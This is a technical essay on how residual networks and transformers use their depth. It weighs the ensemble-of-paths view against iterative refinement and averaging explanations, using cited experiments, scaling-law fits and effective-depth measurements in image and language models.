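A path of length x survives the deletion of d blocks if all x of its blocks are among the n − d that remain. The surviving fraction is therefore

C(n − d, x) / C(n, x).

If ten of 54 blocks are deleted, about 34 per cent of paths of length 5 survive, calculated as (44 × 43 × 42 × 41 × 40) / (54 × 53 × 52 × 51 × 50). The table gives the surviving percentage for several path lengths.

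| Path length in blocks | 1 block deleted | 10 blocks deleted | 20 blocks deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91 | 34 | 9 |
| 10 | 81 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 17 | 69 | 1.5 | 0.005 |
| 27 | 50 | 0.04 | 0.0000003 |

Deleting blocks removes a larger share of the long paths than of the short ones. Veit and colleagues used this to explain why accuracy falls slowly at first, since many effective paths remain even after ten deletions.

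That is true in absolute numbers, but the surviving share is small. Most paths in the 5-to-17 range are near its upper end, so only about 2 per cent of them survive ten deletions. Weighting each path by its gradient raises the share to only about a tenth in the simple model with r = 0.26. Yet the network still classifies about 80 per cent of the images correctly, down from 94 per cent. Either the effective paths are extremely redundant, or the number of surviving paths has little to do with accuracy.

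### What does an ensemble require?

Veit and colleagues never define "ensemble" in their paper, as one of their NeurIPS reviewers pointed out. The reviewer thought the experiments supported the claim that residual networks "behave like" ensembles, but not that they are ensembles, and the published title uses the weaker wording. The reviewer guessed that Veit and colleagues meant something like bagging, which trains models on different random samples of the data and averages their predictions. In such an ensemble, any subset of the members is also a reasonable ensemble.

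Averaging helps because different models make different mistakes. If the errors of M models each have variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/M).

With uncorrelated errors, ten models have a tenth of the variance of one. With perfectly correlated errors, averaging achieves nothing.

This formula is hard to reconcile with treating paths as the ensemble's members. Deleting ten blocks still leaves about 18 trillion paths, so the term containing M is negligible both before and after the deletions. Removing random members from an averaging ensemble of this size should have no visible effect, yet the error tripled. The deletions remove every path that uses the deleted blocks rather than a random selection, which means the paths depend on one another. Each block's weights appear in half of all paths, while a conventional ensemble trains its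 members separately, as another reviewer noted. The paths also don't supply separate outputs to average, because each block acts on the sum of its inputs.

"Ensemble" can also have a looser meaning. Dherin and Munn mention work that treats residual networks as a form of boosting, which trains weak models one after another and adds up their outputs. In that view, the ensemble's members are the 54 blocks, which are not meant to be independent.

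An ensemble's performance can decline smoothly as members are deleted even if the members are all alike. A third reviewer gave the example of an "echo chamber", an ensemble whose members all vote the same way. Suppose each of 54 blocks adds 1 to the score of the correct class, and the highest-scoring wrong class has a score of 40. The answer is still right after deleting any ten blocks, which leaves 44, but wrong after deleting 15, which leaves 39. If the wrong class's score varies from image to image, the error over many images rises smoothly as more blocks are deleted. Shuffling the blocks does no harm, so this network would pass both the deletion and shuffling tests although all its blocks do the same thing.

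### Could small writes explain the robustness?

The reviewer who raised the echo chamber proposed a simpler explanation for the single-deletion result: each write is small compared with the sum of all writes, so removing one changes little. The reviewer reported confirming this in experiments on deep residual networks. Small writes would also help explain the shuffling result. If the writes change each block's input only slightly, each block writes nearly the same thing whatever its position.

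De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, showed why writes start out small relative to the stream. Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a block using their mean and variance over a batch of examples. Before training, this gives every write a variance of about 1, whatever the size of the stream. The stream's variance therefore grows by about 1 with each block. Block l receives a stream with a variance of about l, so its write accounts for about 1/(l + 1) of the variance of the result. For the last of 54 blocks, that is less than 2 per cent.

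De and Smith tested whether deep networks were trainable because each block added only a small amount to the skip connection. They removed the normalisation and scaled down the blocks' outputs directly. Very deep networks still trained, and Dherin and Munn later found the same.

The calculation applies to untrained networks, and it gives the early blocks a much larger share. The first block contributes half of the variance present after it, and the second contributes a third. If these proportions lasted through training, deleting an early block should do visible damage, but Veit and colleagues saw such damage only at downsampling blocks. Deleting a later block probably does little damage largely because its write is small. To tell whether the same is true of the early blocks, we would need to know the sizes of their writes after training.

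The robustness is also not trivial because, as the same reviewer observed, a block could add a constant vector that all later blocks come to rely on. Deleting the block would then disrupt them even if the vector carried no information about the image. The deletion results suggest that trained networks have few such dependencies, and the reviewer thought the reasons were worth investigating.

### Averaging all the sub-networks

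If any subset of a residual network's blocks gave a usable prediction, averaging over all subsets should give a good one. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do ResNets Route?*, tested this on ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, both already trained on ImageNet. The networks have 8 and 16 residual blocks respectively, few enough to run every combination of active and deleted blocks (256 sub-networks for ResNet-18 and 65,536 for ResNet-34).

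The averaged output had the same top class as the full network for only 0.6 per cent of images with ResNet-18 and 2.5 per cent with ResNet-34, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. These networks are not ensembles in the bagging sense.

The test is much harsher than the deletions of Veit and colleagues, because the average sub-network lacks half of the full network's blocks. Each block may also matter more in a network with only 8 or 16 blocks. Sub-networks that keep most of the blocks of a 54-block network might therefore still form a good ensemble.

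Yan and colleagues also asked how much of the output depends on blocks acting together. For two blocks, the joint effect is

(output with both) − (output with block 1 only) − (output with block 2 only) + (output with neither).

This is the inclusion–exclusion method that accounted for the missing 1 in the earlier example. It also works for larger groups, so it can split the output exactly into the effects of single blocks, pairs, triples and so on.

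An ensemble of shallow networks should consist mainly of effects that involve few blocks. But when Yan and colleagues squared the effects and added them up by group size, the total peaked at groups of 5 blocks in a network with 8, and 10 in a network with 16. In ResNet-18, groups of up to three blocks accounted for only about 14 per cent of the total for the predicted class. These figures mean that deleting several blocks has consequences that we couldn't predict from deleting each one separately. They don't measure shares of the output, because large joint effects can have opposite signs and cancel.

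Shrinking the writes made the networks more like ensembles but changed most of their predictions. When Yan and colleagues multiplied every write in ResNet-18 by 0.1, the average group size, weighted by squared effect, fell from 5.0 to 1.1. But even at a factor of 0.5, the network agreed with its original prediction on only 5 per cent of images. The full-strength writes in ResNet-18 are therefore too large for the approximation that treats blocks as separate contributors.

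### A short gradient path can belong to a deep computation

Even if nearly all of the gradient flows through short paths, the computation may still be deep. Gradient paths show how the error signal reaches the weights, not how many sequential steps the network takes to compute its output. If we train a residual network one block at a time, freezing each block before adding the next, no gradient passes through more than one block. But block 54 still works on a stream that the 53 earlier blocks have shaped, and the finished network can compute functions that need all 54 blocks in sequence.

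Wu, Shen and van den Hengel (2016), in *Wider or Deeper*, describe very deep residual networks similarly. They define effective depth as the number of residual blocks that a gradient can pass through before it vanishes, and take it to be 17 for the 110-layer network. A block further than that from the output gets no useful gradient through the longest routes. Its output serves as preprocessed input to the last blocks, which do not help to improve it. They call such a network "over-deepened". They also reject the view that the network is an exponentially large ensemble, and instead count one sub-network for each term of the output sum.

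Veit and colleagues sampled gradients from a network that had finished training, yet drew conclusions about the whole of training. One reviewer pointed out that a layer's gradient can be small either because the signal vanished before reaching it or because the layer has little left to learn. The reviewer asked for a plot of gradients over the course of training, which would have helped to separate these cases.

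### Replacing depth with width

If very deep networks rely on short paths, a shallower network with more going on in parallel should do about as well. Abdi and Nahavandi (2016), in *Multi-Residual Networks*, tested this by putting k functions side by side in each block:

yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ¹(yᵢ₋₁) + … + fᵢᵏ(yᵢ₋₁).

A network with 14 weight layers and ten functions per block had 1.7 million weights, the same as the 110-layer network. Its CIFAR-10 error was 6.42 per cent, compared with the 6.61 and 6.37 per cent that He and colleagues reported for their two 110-layer designs. A network with 8 layers and 23 functions per block had an error of 7.37 per cent.

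The match with 110 layers is less close than it looks, because Abdi and Nahavandi obtained a median of 6.02 per cent when they trained the later 110-layer design themselves. The following table gives their direct comparisons, as medians of five runs. The two networks in each row have about the same number of weights.

| Weights | Deep network | Error (%) | Shallower network, 4 functions per block | Error (%) |
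|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 million | 24 layers | 7.75 | 8 layers | 9.28 |
| 1.0 million | 68 layers | 6.27 | 20 layers | 6.31 |
| 1.7 million | 110 layers | 6.02 | 30 layers | 5.89 |

Depth clearly helps up to a point, which Abdi and Nahavandi put at about 20 layers for this dataset and design. Beyond that, adding width works about as well as adding depth. They found a similar pattern on ImageNet. A 101-layer network with two functions per block had slightly lower error than an ordinary 200-layer network (21.53 against 21.66 per cent), but an 18-layer network with two functions per block had higher error than an ordinary 34-layer one (27.39 against 26.73 per cent).

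Abdi and Nahavandi attribute the success of their networks partly to the number of paths, which they give as 2ᵏⁿ for n blocks of k functions each. But this formula counts the ways to switch the functions on and off. Functions in the same block don't feed into each other, so a path can go through at most one of them, and the number of paths is (k + 1)ⁿ. The 14-layer network has six blocks, so it has 11⁶ (about 1.8 million) paths. The 110-layer network has ten billion times as many but is only slightly more accurate, so the number of paths evidently contributes very little.

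Wu and colleagues also used their analysis to design a wider network with 17 residual blocks, so that gradients could reach every block along every path. It clearly outperformed the 200-layer ResNet on ImageNet. But the networks differed in both width and depth, and a wide network can have several times as many weights for the same memory use, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of path length.

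All this is good evidence that image networks of the time were deeper than their tasks required. It is weaker evidence about how the deep networks worked, since two networks can reach the same accuracy in different ways.

### Do the important paths get longer during training?

Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, argued that the balance between short and long paths shifts as a network learns. In their model of a network with p layers, the paths of length r have a total weight proportional to

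C(p − 1, r − 1) βʳ,

where β increases with the width of the layers and the size of the weights. In a deep network, nearly all of the weight lies close to a fraction β/(1 + β) of the full depth. This is the formula from the simple gradient model, with β as the factor for each step. For 100 layers, the peak is near length 9 if β = 0.1, near 33 if β = 0.5 and near 67 if β = 2.

Under a common weight initialisation, β equals the probability that a ReLU lets its input through, which is less than 1, so the peak starts below half the depth. Batch normalisation initially lowers the peak further, but it includes a learned scale factor, and if training raises this factor, longer paths gain weight. Littwin and Wolf proved, for a simplified network with a single skip connection, that the scale factor of the skipped layers rises once the long path supplies more of the gradient than the short one. They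 attribute this to the short paths learning first and the long ones taking over when the short ones have little left to learn.

If this is right, the range of 5 to 17 blocks describes one network at the end of training, not residual networks in general. Wide layers or large weights could make long paths dominant.

The evidence is thin, though. The derivation relies on assumptions from earlier work, for instance that the distinct weights are spread evenly through the network, and Littwin and Wolf say that such assumptions do not hold. In their main experiment, they trained a ten-layer network to distinguish 50 clusters of random points. The scale factors grew, but they didn't measure how much paths of different lengths contributed. They also concede that the collection of paths is "not a real ensemble due to obvious dependencies".

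### Path lengths in attention networks

In attention networks, researchers can evaluate paths by their outputs instead of their gradients. With the attention patterns held fixed, the output of a network without MLPs is exactly a sum over paths, so Dong and colleagues could compute some of the terms and discard the rest. They trained small six-layer networks on three tasks: memorising random yes-or-no labels for the tokens of 500 sentences, sorting letters into alphabetical order, and deciding which points in a set lie on its outer boundary. They then randomly sampled paths of a given length, added their outputs and used only this sum to make predictions.

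Paths through a single head did best, with accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks. Longer paths did little better than guessing, and the path that bypasses every head contained no useful information. Dong and colleagues concluded that transformers rely almost entirely on short paths and behave like ensembles of shallow networks. They added that the networks in the ensemble are interdependent, since each head belongs to many paths.

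The accuracy of short paths is more direct evidence than the gradients, because it concerns the network's outputs. But the path formula leaves out how the model computed the attention patterns. It counts a head in the sixth layer as a single step, even though the head's pattern depends on all five earlier layers. The accuracy of short paths therefore depends, to an unknown extent, on the heads they supposedly bypass.

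Dong and colleagues also compared path-length distributions in several transformers and suggested that models dominated by long paths, of which GPT-3 was the most extreme, may use their size less efficiently. But these distributions depend heavily on what counts as one step. In a network with 12 attention blocks of 12 heads each, a path can take any of the 12 heads or the skip connection at each block. The average path goes through a head in about 11 of the 12 blocks, and 38 per cent of paths go through a head in all of them. If we treat each attention block as a single unit, the average falls to 6 blocks, and only one path in 4,096 goes through every block.

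## Do successive blocks refine one estimate?

A residual network keeps working after we delete or swap a few of its blocks. *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) proposes that this is because neighbouring blocks estimate the same features, with the first block making a rough estimate and the later ones improving it. If we delete a block, the next one receives a slightly worse estimate of the features it expects. If we swap two blocks, each still receives the kind of input it can use. This explanation doesn't rely on an ensemble of paths.

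Greff and colleagues call this refinement unrolled iterative estimation. It applies within a stage, a run of blocks between two changes in the size of the representation. The 54 blocks of ResNet-110, for example, form three stages of 18 blocks. They keep the common idea that a deep network builds up from simple features to abstract ones, but assign each level of abstraction to a stage instead of a layer. If they are right, the stage is the natural unit for asking what a network represents, and a single block only improves the stage's estimate.

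### A condition on the error

Let A be the final value of some feature for a given image, and aₖ the estimate of it after block k. Greff and colleagues require that

E[aₖ − A] = 0,

where E is the average over images. An estimate may be wrong for any one image, but it must not be too high or too low on average. Subtracting this condition for one block from the same condition for the next gives E[aₖ − aₖ₋₁] = 0. In a residual network, aₖ − aₖ₋₁ is the block's write, so the condition holds throughout a stage if every write averages to zero.

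The same condition leads to highway networks, a slightly older design with learned gates. Suppose that a block computes a fresh estimate H instead of a correction. The combination

aₖ = (1 − T) aₖ₋₁ + T H

stays correct on average because the two weights sum to 1. If the errors of the two estimates are independent, the best T is the old estimate's variance divided by the sum of both variances. With variances of 4 (old) and 1 (new), T is 0.8 and the combined estimate has a variance of 0.8, lower than either. A highway network learns to compute T for each feature and input.

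To test the condition, Greff and colleagues ran 5,000 ImageNet pictures through a trained ResNet-50. In the first three of its four stages, the average error was close to zero at every block, and the standard deviation of the error shrank from block to block. In the fourth stage, the estimates were too low on average.

These results are weaker evidence than they seem. A block could replace a feature with an unrelated one that has the same average, and the condition would still hold. The shrinking spread is also hard to interpret because A is unknown, so any measurement needs a stand-in. If we use the stage's final output, the "error" after block k is the sum of the remaining blocks' writes, which usually shrinks as fewer blocks remain, even if the stream wanders at random.

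Images that strongly activate individual filters give more specific evidence. For one filter in the first stage of a ResNet-50, the nine image patches that activated it most after the first block included three light sources and six shiny highlights. In later blocks, eight of the top nine showed highlights. The filter became more selective but still responded to the same kind of feature.

Refinement by addition doesn't suit every task, however. On ImageNet, residual and highway networks of equal size performed about equally well, with top-5 errors of 7.17 and 7.53 per cent. But in a small language model, replacing two highway layers with four residual layers raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 79.1 to 91.3, almost as high as with plain layers. Greff and colleagues suggest that this model needs to replace some features outright, which a highway layer's gate makes easy.

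### Moving down the loss gradient

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, give refinement a more precise meaning, namely that each block changes the stream in a direction that reduces the loss. Let ℒ(h) be the loss we would get by applying the final classifier directly to the stream h. If a block's write f(h) is small, then

ℒ(h + f(h)) ≈ ℒ(h) + f(h) · ∇ℒ(h),

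where ∇ℒ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the stream. Applying this to one block after another gives

final loss ≈ ℒ(hᵢ) + Σⱼ fⱼ(hⱼ) · ∇ℒ(hⱼ),

with the sum running over the blocks from i onwards. Training can lower the final loss by making these products negative, so that each write points partly against the gradient. The blocks would then resemble steps of gradient descent, except that they adjust the stream instead of the weights.

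The argument only requires the sum over blocks to be negative. One block could raise the loss and prepare the stream for a later block that lowers it by more. So Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the cosine between each block's write and the gradient of the loss in four residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. The average cosine was negative for every block, and more negative for later ones.

For the last block of ResNet-110, the cosine between the write and the gradient was about −0.1. This is well beyond chance, since the stream there contains 4,096 numbers and two random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude. But only about 1 per cent of the write's squared length lies along the gradient, and we can't infer from the first-order argument what the rest is for.

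The importance of the early blocks varied across the four networks. In the two without learned convolutions between stages, the first block added an update up to twice as large as its input, and deleting that block was catastrophic, while deleting most of the later blocks had little effect. The early blocks were much less critical in ResNet-110 and a wide residual network, which do have learned convolutions between stages. Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that some layers have to build the network's representation, and that the early blocks do it when no other layers can. Where refinement begins therefore depends on the architecture.

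### Repeating the last block

If a block has learned a general refinement step, applying it again should improve the estimate, or at least not worsen it. Jastrzębski and colleagues applied the last block of ResNet-110 another 20 times. The stream's values exploded, so they scaled down the block's output and tried again. The training loss then fell from 0.0012 to 0.0010, but the test loss rose.

Test accuracy also rose slightly. The gain came from borderline images, where changing a probability by less than 10 per cent would flip the answer. Accuracy on these rose from 43 to 53 per cent, but there were only about 51 of them, so the gain amounts to five more correct answers in a test set of 10,000.

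Sharing weights is a related test, because blocks that all perform the same step could use the same weights. Sharing the weights of all blocks after the fourth in each stage of ResNet-110 made it worse than a 38-layer network with as many weights. Giving each repetition its own batch normalisation solved most of the problem and brought the test error to 6.62 per cent, compared with 6.99 per cent for the 38-layer network and 6.13 per cent for ResNet-110 with separate weights. The blocks apparently do similar work, but the differences between them help reduce error.

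Lippl, Peters and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *Can neural networks benefit from objectives that encourage iterative convergent computations?*, show how residual networks differ from iterative methods. They trained a small residual network to invert a simple linear function. Its intermediate estimates approached the answer smoothly, but repeating the last block carried the estimate past the answer at about the same speed. A true iterative method would have slowed down as it neared the answer and stayed there. When they constrained the blocks of image classifiers to make them converge, accuracy fell.

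Li and Papyan (2024), in *Residual Alignment*, found similar constant-speed motion in trained image classifiers. As an image passes through the network, its representation moves in nearly equal steps along a straight line. They trace this to the blocks' derivatives, which come to amplify the same few directions during training. Once the pattern has set in, the i-th block multiplies the stream's component along the main direction by about 1 + 1/i. The successive factors are 2, 3/2, 4/3 and so on, so the component grows to 2, 3 and 4 times its original size, which is an equal step each time. The alignment did not appear in networks without skip connections. (Li and Papyan trained with unusually strong weight decay, which makes the pattern clearer.)

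A network whose blocks move the representation in equal steps along one line is close to the "echo chamber" that a reviewer of Veit and colleagues' paper described, so it would also tolerate having its blocks deleted or shuffled. That tolerance could therefore be explained without assuming independent ensemble members or blocks that correct one another's errors.

### What would tell refinement from an ensemble?

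Both views predict that a network will survive mild damage, so we need to find predictions on which they differ. The table compares refinement with the clearest kind of ensemble, in which the members' errors are independent and the network averages their outputs.

| | Averaging ensemble | Refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Order of blocks | Makes no difference | Matters if later blocks make finer corrections, but not if every step is the same |
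| Squared error with n blocks | Falls as 1/n, down to any error the members share | Falls exponentially if each step removes a fixed share of the error |
| Blocks at stage boundaries | Matter no more than others | Matter more, because they change the representation |

The evidence on order is inconclusive. Error rises smoothly as blocks are shuffled, so order matters somewhat. This is evidence against viewing the network as a pure averaging ensemble, but not against viewing it as a looser kind of ensemble. The shuffling also couldn't test whether blocks from different stages are interchangeable, because their inputs have different sizes.

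The evidence from stage boundaries supports the refinement view. Deleting a downsampling block did the most damage, and path counts can't explain why. Still, the members of an ensemble can differ in importance, and the fact that blocks at the boundaries write larger updates might be enough to explain the difference.

Another test is whether later blocks compensate for damage to earlier ones. Members of an averaging ensemble work separately, so they can't compensate for a missing member. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) supports iterative inference by citing evidence that transformers compensate in this way, which is known as self-repair.

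The remaining test is how fast the error falls as depth grows. Researchers have recently studied this in language models.

### How a language model's loss depends on depth

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, separated the effect of depth on loss from the effects of width and training data. They used results from Chinchilla, a family of language models that DeepMind trained to study how loss depends on model size and data. For a model with width m (the length of the stream's vector), ℓ transformer layers and D training tokens, they fitted

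loss = c₁/m^α + c₂/ℓ^β + c₃/D^γ + L₀,

where L₀ is the loss that would remain in an infinitely large, fully trained model. The fit to 203 data points gave a depth exponent β of 1.2 ± 0.3. An exponent of 1 means that doubling the depth halves the part of the loss due to limited depth. When they left out two layers, because the first and last behave differently from the others, the exponent was 1.1 ± 0.2.

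Liu and colleagues consider three ways in which depth could reduce loss:

- **Composition.** Each layer builds a new level of abstraction from the previous one.
- **Smooth dynamics.** The layers follow a smooth curve in small steps, and more layers follow it more closely. This is the nearest of the three to iterative refinement.
- **Averaging.** Each layer makes its own attempt at the whole transformation, and their errors partly cancel.

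One test for composition is to measure how far each layer turns the stream's vector. In Pythia-410m, an open model with 24 transformer layers, the first and last layers turned it by almost 90 degrees and most of the middle layers by roughly 26 degrees. This pattern held for 99.6 per cent of tokens. Most of the exceptions checked were the first tokens of documents, which hardly changed in the middle layers. In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer turned the vector less, with the average angle roughly proportional to 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of layers. If layers built up levels of abstraction, we would instead expect simple tokens to stop changing early and deeper models to add new steps after the old ones.

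Smooth dynamics and averaging both predict small, even steps, but they predict different exponents for how the loss falls with the number of layers, ℓ. If the layers approximate a smooth curve by ℓ straight steps, each covering 1/ℓ of the way, each step has an error of about 1/ℓ². If these errors are independent, they add up to about √ℓ × 1/ℓ², or 1/ℓ^1.5. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the total error, so it falls as 1/ℓ³. With averaging, the squared error falls as 1/ℓ, as in any ensemble with independent errors, and so does the loss.

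Liu and colleagues checked this by training small residual networks with 6 to 48 blocks to imitate a "teacher" network with 128. When all the teacher's blocks had the same weights, its stream followed a smooth curve and the students' exponent approached 3 by the end of training. When the teacher's blocks had unrelated random weights, its stream followed a jagged route and the exponent stayed near 1. The successive writes of this second group of students were nearly perpendicular, as in the language models, whereas smooth motion would make them point in similar directions. Liu and colleagues therefore favour averaging as the explanation for language models.

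### How strong is the case for averaging?

The measured exponent is six standard errors below 3, which is good evidence against fully trained smooth dynamics if the fitted formula is right. But the formula assumes a power law in depth, and the deeper Chinchilla models are generally also wider, so the effects of depth and width are hard to separate. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, found that an exponent of exactly 1 is also consistent with Pythia's losses, but they fitted three other constants to only six models and acknowledge that the Pythia evidence on depth is less conclusive. The law may also have limits. Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, report higher losses in very deep, narrow models, though from single training runs.

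An exponent near 1 doesn't rule out smooth dynamics in a model whose training is incomplete. The students of the smooth teacher also had exponents near 1 early in training, and still had them at the end when the teacher's output probabilities were concentrated on a few options. Next-token predictions are often concentrated too, and Liu and Gore use this to explain why language models' losses fall slowly during training. Liu and colleagues reply that the exponent for language models describes the loss left after training. This assumes that the data term in their formula has removed the effect of incomplete training.

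The nearly perpendicular writes are a problem for averaging as well. If every layer wrote the same correct vector s plus an independent error of typical size σ, the cosine between two writes would be about

|s|² / (|s|² + σ²).

A value near zero would mean that the shared part is tiny compared with the errors. Layers would also produce perpendicular writes if each contributed something different and no averaging took place.

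Refinement can also produce a power law. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) analyses a simplified transformer that infers a linear rule from examples in its input. It uses linear attention, without softmax, and its layers carry out steps of gradient descent, which is refinement in the strict sense. Each step removes a fixed share of the error in each direction of the data, and the share is larger in directions where the data vary more. Ten steps leave 0.1 per cent of the error in a direction where each step removes half, but 90 per cent where each step removes 1 per cent. Deeper models reduce the error in directions where the data vary less and less, and if the amount of variation across directions follows a power law, so does the total loss as depth increases. The exponent depends on the data and can equal 1. The table's contrast between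 1/n and exponential decay therefore holds only when all the error shrinks at the same rate.

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, offer a reason why averaging might nevertheless arise in transformers. In their model, L attention layers all read the same unchanged examples, and the output is the average of the layers' predictions. The earlier formula for averaged errors then applies, with layers as the ensemble's members. The squared error is exactly

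C + (A − C)/L,

where A is the layers' mean squared error and C, the shared part, is the mean product of the errors of two different layers. The second term falls as 1/L if A and C don't change with depth.

In one task Peng and colleagues used, the model had to find the two examples most similar to a query and average their labels. With softmax attention, A and C settled to constants as depth grew, and the fitted exponent was close to 1 for every data distribution they tried. With linear attention, the loss stopped improving after one or two layers. They attribute the difference to softmax, which lets each layer focus on the relevant examples. But they built the averaging into this model by keeping the examples fixed. More realistic versions showed similar signs of 1/L scaling, though Peng and colleagues don't claim the same mechanism operates in full language models.

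The case for averaging in language models is plausible but rests mostly on eliminating two alternatives, and Liu and colleagues accept that other mechanisms could produce the same results. Even if they are right, the ensemble's members are layers, not paths, because averaging 2ⁿ independent paths would halve the error with every added block, much faster than the measured rate.

### Stages without visible boundaries

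Similar layers could average their estimates while different groups of layers perform different functions. Liu and colleagues suggest that a language model may need only a limited number of distinct functions, each performed by a group of layers, and that adding depth mainly makes the groups larger. Such a group would correspond to a stage in an image network, but a language model's residual stream has the same width throughout, so the architecture doesn't show where one group ends and the next begins.

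They looked for groups in Pythia-12B with the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle". They corrupted the embeddings of "The Space Needle" so that the model failed, then restored the stream's original value at one position and depth at a time. This helped in a region of earlier layers, where the model seems to retrieve information about the Space Needle, and in a separate region of later layers, where it seems to use "downtown" to select the city. Within each region, the benefit varied irregularly from layer to layer, as we might expect if several layers contribute. Although this is only one prompt in one model, it shows how experiments could locate a stage that the architecture doesn't mark.

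## How much of their depth do language models use?

If many layers of a language model do similar work, as Liu and colleagues argue, an 80-layer model might manage with far fewer. Researchers have tried to measure how much of a model's depth does distinct work, and they usually call the result its effective depth. But some of them measure the size of each layer's write, others the effect of that write on later layers, and others how similar the accumulated stream is at different depths. For models of similar size, the results range from less than two layers to more than 90 per cent of the total. (For image networks, Wu and colleagues used the same term for the number of residual blocks a gradient can pass through.)

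### The size and direction of each write

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) studied the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models, focusing on the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. For each layer, they divided the norm of the combined attention and MLP output by the norm of the residual stream to which it was added. This ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and rose again only in the last few layers.

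Some decline in the relative size of writes follows from the architecture, much as De and Smith showed for image networks. Before training, all writes have about the same length, while the stream grows with each layer. If the writes are perpendicular to one another, their size relative to the stream falls from about 0.22 after 20 layers to 0.11 after 80. Training could offset this by enlarging the weights of later layers, but most developers use weight decay, which penalises large weights. These effects would explain a gradual decline, but not a sudden drop in the middle of the network.

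A longer stream also makes a write of the same size less effective. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that because blocks normalise their input, their output depends on the stream's direction and hardly at all on its length. A perpendicular write of length 1 turns a stream of length 5 by about 11 degrees, but a stream of length 50 by only about 1 degree. A small write can still change the predicted token if the top two tokens have nearly equal scores.

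Csordás and colleagues also measured the cosine between each write and the stream. A negative cosine means the layer removes some of what is there, a positive cosine means it strengthens what is there, and a cosine near zero means it adds something in a new direction. The cosine was near zero in the first layer, then positive, then mostly negative until the middle of the model, where it became positive again. They concluded that the second half mainly strengthens existing features, but noted that the cosine can hide new information. For example, if the stream is (10, 0) and the write is (−1, 3), the cosine is −0.32, which looks like erasure, although nine tenths of the write's squared length is in a new direction.

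### Skipping one layer at a time

To find out which later layers depend on a given layer, Csordás and colleagues ran the same text through the model twice. In the first run, they recorded the write wₗ of every layer l. In the second, they skipped one layer, s, by passing its input on unchanged, and recorded the new writes w̄ₗ. The effect of layer s on a later layer l is

‖wₗ − w̄ₗ‖ / ‖wₗ‖,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. A value of 0 means that layer l writes exactly the same thing without layer s, and a value of 1 means that the change is as large as the original write. The layers in between also react to the skip, so the measure includes indirect influence. For each pair of layers, they kept the largest value over all tokens and texts, so that a layer the model needs only occasionally would still show up. This makes small values convincing, but a large one may come from a single token.

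Skipping a layer in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B considerably changed what later layers wrote to the residual stream. Skipping one in the second half changed those writes much less, but it changed the model's output probabilities about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. Csordás and colleagues concluded that the late layers make important but largely independent contributions to the current prediction. If so, paths that go through several late layers in a row add little to it.

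A variant of the test skipped the layer only up to a chosen position in the text and measured the effect only at later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model then had hardly any effect. These layers apparently help to predict the next token without leaving much in the stream for later tokens to use. This is consistent with the logit lens results, in which early predictions began to approach the final ones at about the same depth.

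Part of this result comes from the design of the test. A change at one position can reach later positions only through attention in higher layers, so a layer near the top has few chances to influence them, and the last layer has none. The test also uses the same text in both runs, so it leaves out the influence that late layers have when a model generates text, where they help choose the next token, which becomes input for everything that follows. Neither point explains why the effect drops as early as the middle of the network.

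Most of the main figures in the paper rest on only ten randomly chosen problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. The pattern was similar in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, and weaker but still visible in Qwen 3 8B and 14B. Judging by the size of the writes, Qwen 3 32B instead used all its layers, and the late ones more than the early ones. Until about layer 40 of 64, its layers hardly built on each other's results from earlier positions, and after that nearly all of those results mattered.

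*From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan et al., 2026) adapted the skipping test to 26 protein sequence models from seven model families. Skipping late layers usually had little effect on later computations, and in most families this pattern was clearer in larger models. But in the ESM3 family, the weakest effects were mainly in the earliest layers, so weak late layers are common in transformers but not universal.

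### Do larger models and harder questions use more layers?

If a model solves a problem in several steps without writing them down, each step has to happen in a later layer than the steps it builds on. Harder problems should therefore make more use of late layers. To test this, Csordás and colleagues combined the skipping results into a depth score,

d = Σ l·eₗ / Σ eₗ,

where eₗ is the effect of skipping layer l on later positions. If the layers of a four-layer model have effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 2, and if the order is reversed it is 3. They used 20 examples for each level of difficulty in two datasets: MQuAKE, whose questions chain several facts together, and MATH, a set of graded maths problems. The score did not rise with the number of facts or the difficulty of the problem. But since it counts only effects on later positions, it would miss any steps that late layers carry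 out at the position of the answer itself.

Another of their tests avoids this limitation. They replaced the stream at one token and one layer with an uninformative average, to find the last layer at which the model still needed that token. In an arithmetic problem, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the model, and the numbers for later steps did not matter at deeper layers than the others. However, this evidence comes from only a few prompts.

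Hu, Zhou and Zhang turned two of these methods into numerical scores in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025). Their cosine score is the layer at which the cosine between write and stream changes from negative to positive. Their logit-lens score is the layer at which the early prediction starts to resemble the final one, which they defined in two ways. One is where the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, falls below half its maximum. The other is where the five most likely tokens first overlap with the final five by more than 30 per cent. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, as fractions of the total depth.

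| Model | Transformer layers | Cosine | Logit lens, KL divergence | Logit lens, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
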